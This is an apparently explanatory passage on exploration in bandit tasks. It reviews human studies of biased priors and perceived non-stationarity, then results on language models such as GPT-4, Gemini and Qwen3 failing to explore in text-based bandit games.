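People can also start with the wrong prior. In *Why so gloomy?*, Guo and Yu (2018) had 107 students play 200 games each, with 15 choices per game among four fishing holes in a lake. The holes' success rates came from Beta distributions with a mean of 0.67 at two rich lakes and 0.33 at two poor ones, and students saw sample catches from each lake beforehand. After each game, 32 of the students estimated the success rates of the holes they had never tried. Their estimates were significantly too low at three of the four lakes and didn't differ significantly between rich and poor lakes.

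This isn't the hot stove effect, because the students had no bad results from those holes. The untried holes weren't worse on average either, since the success rates were independent and students couldn't know in advance which holes were poor.

The students still earned only slightly less than an optimal planner would have. Guo and Yu attribute this to one mistake partly making up for another. The students' choices best fitted a model in which success rates change without warning about once every three or four choices, although the actual rates never changed during a game.

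An agent that believes its options can change gives less weight to old observations. Suppose the worker thinks that each stall has a one-in-four chance every day of getting a new cook, whose share of good lunches is drawn from the worker's uniform prior. A bad first lunch at B lowers her estimate for B to 1/3, but the estimate moves a quarter of the way back to 1/2 each day she stays away. After five days it is 0.46. The posterior-mean rule can therefore bring her back to B even though she has no wish to explore.

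In Guo and Yu's simulations, an agent that wrongly expected reward rates to change and chose with some randomness earned more if its prior mean was too low. This is probably because such an agent switches too often, and low expectations of the other arms keep it at a good one for longer.

Researchers can also misjudge how much people explore if they wrongly assume that people don't expect change. Guo and Yu (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World*, reanalysed 128 games by each of 21 people. In half of the games, players had seen one option four times, another twice and the third not at all before their first free choice. Under a model in which estimates can drift, more than half of the first free choices in these games favoured an option that ranked highest only with an uncertainty bonus. Under a standard reinforcement-learning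 model fitted to the same first choices, uncertainty explained fewer of them and expected reward explained more.

When nobody has tried an option, a player's first choice reveals only the sum of the option's prior mean and its exploration bonus. A player with a prior mean of 60 and no bonus makes the same choice as one with a prior mean of 40 and a bonus of 20, although only the second is exploring.

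### Language models and suffix failures

A language model can play a bandit game in text. The researcher describes the arms, lists the past choices and rewards, and asks for the next choice. The model's weights stay fixed, so anything it learns about the arms during the game must come from the list. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 this way. In the main problem, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%, and most runs lasted 100 rounds.

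Total reward is too noisy to compare players over so few runs and rounds, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted suffix failures. A run has a suffix failure at round t if the player never chooses the best arm from round t to the end. Banihashem and colleagues used a similar measure in their simulations of optimists and pessimists. The table shows the results for t = 50. "Averages supplied" means the prompt gave the number of trials and average reward for each button instead of the raw list.

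| Player | Runs | Runs with a suffix failure | Rounds spent on the arm with the highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1,000 | 1% | 62% |
| Upper confidence bound | 1,000 | 2% | 76% |
| Sample-mean rule | 1,000 | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 10 | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, averages supplied | 10 | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, asked for a probability for each arm | 10 | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4, averages supplied, hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning | 10 | 0% | 69% |

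With the basic prompt, GPT-4 failed about as often as the sample-mean rule, and in 20 runs of 500 rounds each it failed more than 60% of the time. At 100 rounds, this would have been impossible to see from rewards alone, because GPT-4's median run scored 0.63 and the upper-confidence-bound rule's scored only 0.55, on a scale from 0 (always choosing a worse arm) to 1 (always choosing the best).

Asking for probabilities prevented suffix failures, but only because GPT-4 kept choosing all five arms about equally often, which also loses reward. Only the prompt in the last row worked. In 40 longer runs, GPT-4 had a failure rate of 3% with that prompt, compared with 12% with the raw list. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout.

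### Newer models

Newer models can do as well as a standard bandit algorithm, but some of them rely more on the arms' names than on their rewards. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct with UCB1 on three arms with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25. Each condition was run ten times. In the simplest version, each arm gave the same reward every time, so one trial was enough to learn its value.

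Austin and colleagues measured regret as a share of the loss from always choosing the worst arm. UCB1's regret was 0.15. When the arms had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Gemini matched UCB1 and Qwen3 came within 0.01 of it, while OLMo's regret was between 0.29 and 0.47. The researchers then named the best arm "Lowest" and the worst arm "Highest". Qwen3's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90 and OLMo's to between 0.79 and 1.00, while Gemini's stayed between 0.17 and 0.27. Gemini's highest regret, 0.56, came in a clothing-recommendation task where general knowledge about clothes favored the wrong arm.

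A Bayesian-unbiased agent that believed the labels would fail in the same way. It would start with "Highest", receive 25 points, and expect even less from "Intermediate" and "Lowest". It would therefore keep choosing "Highest", get 25 points each time, and never discover its mistake.

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, which doesn't change which arm is best. The models generally explored more when rewards were negative. An agent whose prior mean for each arm is around zero would do this too, because a negative reward makes the untried arms look better than the one it tried. But a model might instead switch because it associates negative numbers with failure.

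Warning the models about misleading names and telling them to explore made them try more arms. This usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased regret when they were accurate.

Early commitment also appears in other tasks. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models had a limited number of queries to find the best solution, and simple strategies that explored first and exploited later beat them on every task. One task was to find the highest point of a hidden curve. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, failed at this, it often settled early near a lower peak and spent most of its remaining queries close by.

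Training can help models explore, depending on what it rewards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned to explore by training on the records of other learning algorithms or of experts. But *When Greedy Wins* (2025) had less success with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters trained on bandit games and tested over 300 rounds. The trained models had lower regret than the untrained model, but they had more suffix failures and started exploiting sooner. A good average can hide such failures, as it did in Villar and colleagues' simulated trials, so rewarding a model for its average score in short games may teach it to commit to one arm early.

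Most of these newer results come from small or mid-sized models, so they don't settle how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

### Different rules, the same choices

A suffix failure shows that a player has stopped trying the best arm, but not why. When the prompt supplied the averages, GPT-4 chose the leading arm in 99% of rounds, following the sample-mean rule almost exactly. With the basic prompt, it failed nearly as often but chose the leading arm only 52% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed that it then tended to stay with one arm for several rounds. It may have been repeating its previous choice or miscalculating the averages from the raw list.

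People have a bias towards repeating their choices, which is easy to mistake for following the posterior-mean rule. A Bayesian-unbiased agent with independent beliefs always repeats a successful choice, and so does someone acting out of habit. Their choices can differ only after a failure, when the agent sometimes switches.

Short games cause a similar problem, because a perfect planner also takes the highest posterior mean when only one choice is left. A known rule can also choose differently depending on the record it starts from. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave an upper-confidence-bound algorithm records of 30 rounds and asked for its next choice. It picked the least-tried arm 46% of the time when the earlier choices had been random, but only 9% of the time when it had made them itself.

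A better test keeps the record fixed and changes only how useful new information would be. The horizon task does this by varying the number of choices left, and a researcher could do the same with a language model by changing the number of rounds stated in the prompt. Nussenbaum (2024) adds a control in a game where people pick apples from two trees. In some blocks, players also see the apple they would have got from the other tree. They learn the same amount whichever tree they choose, so a longer game should no longer make them favor the less familiar one. If it still did, the value of information could not explain the preference.
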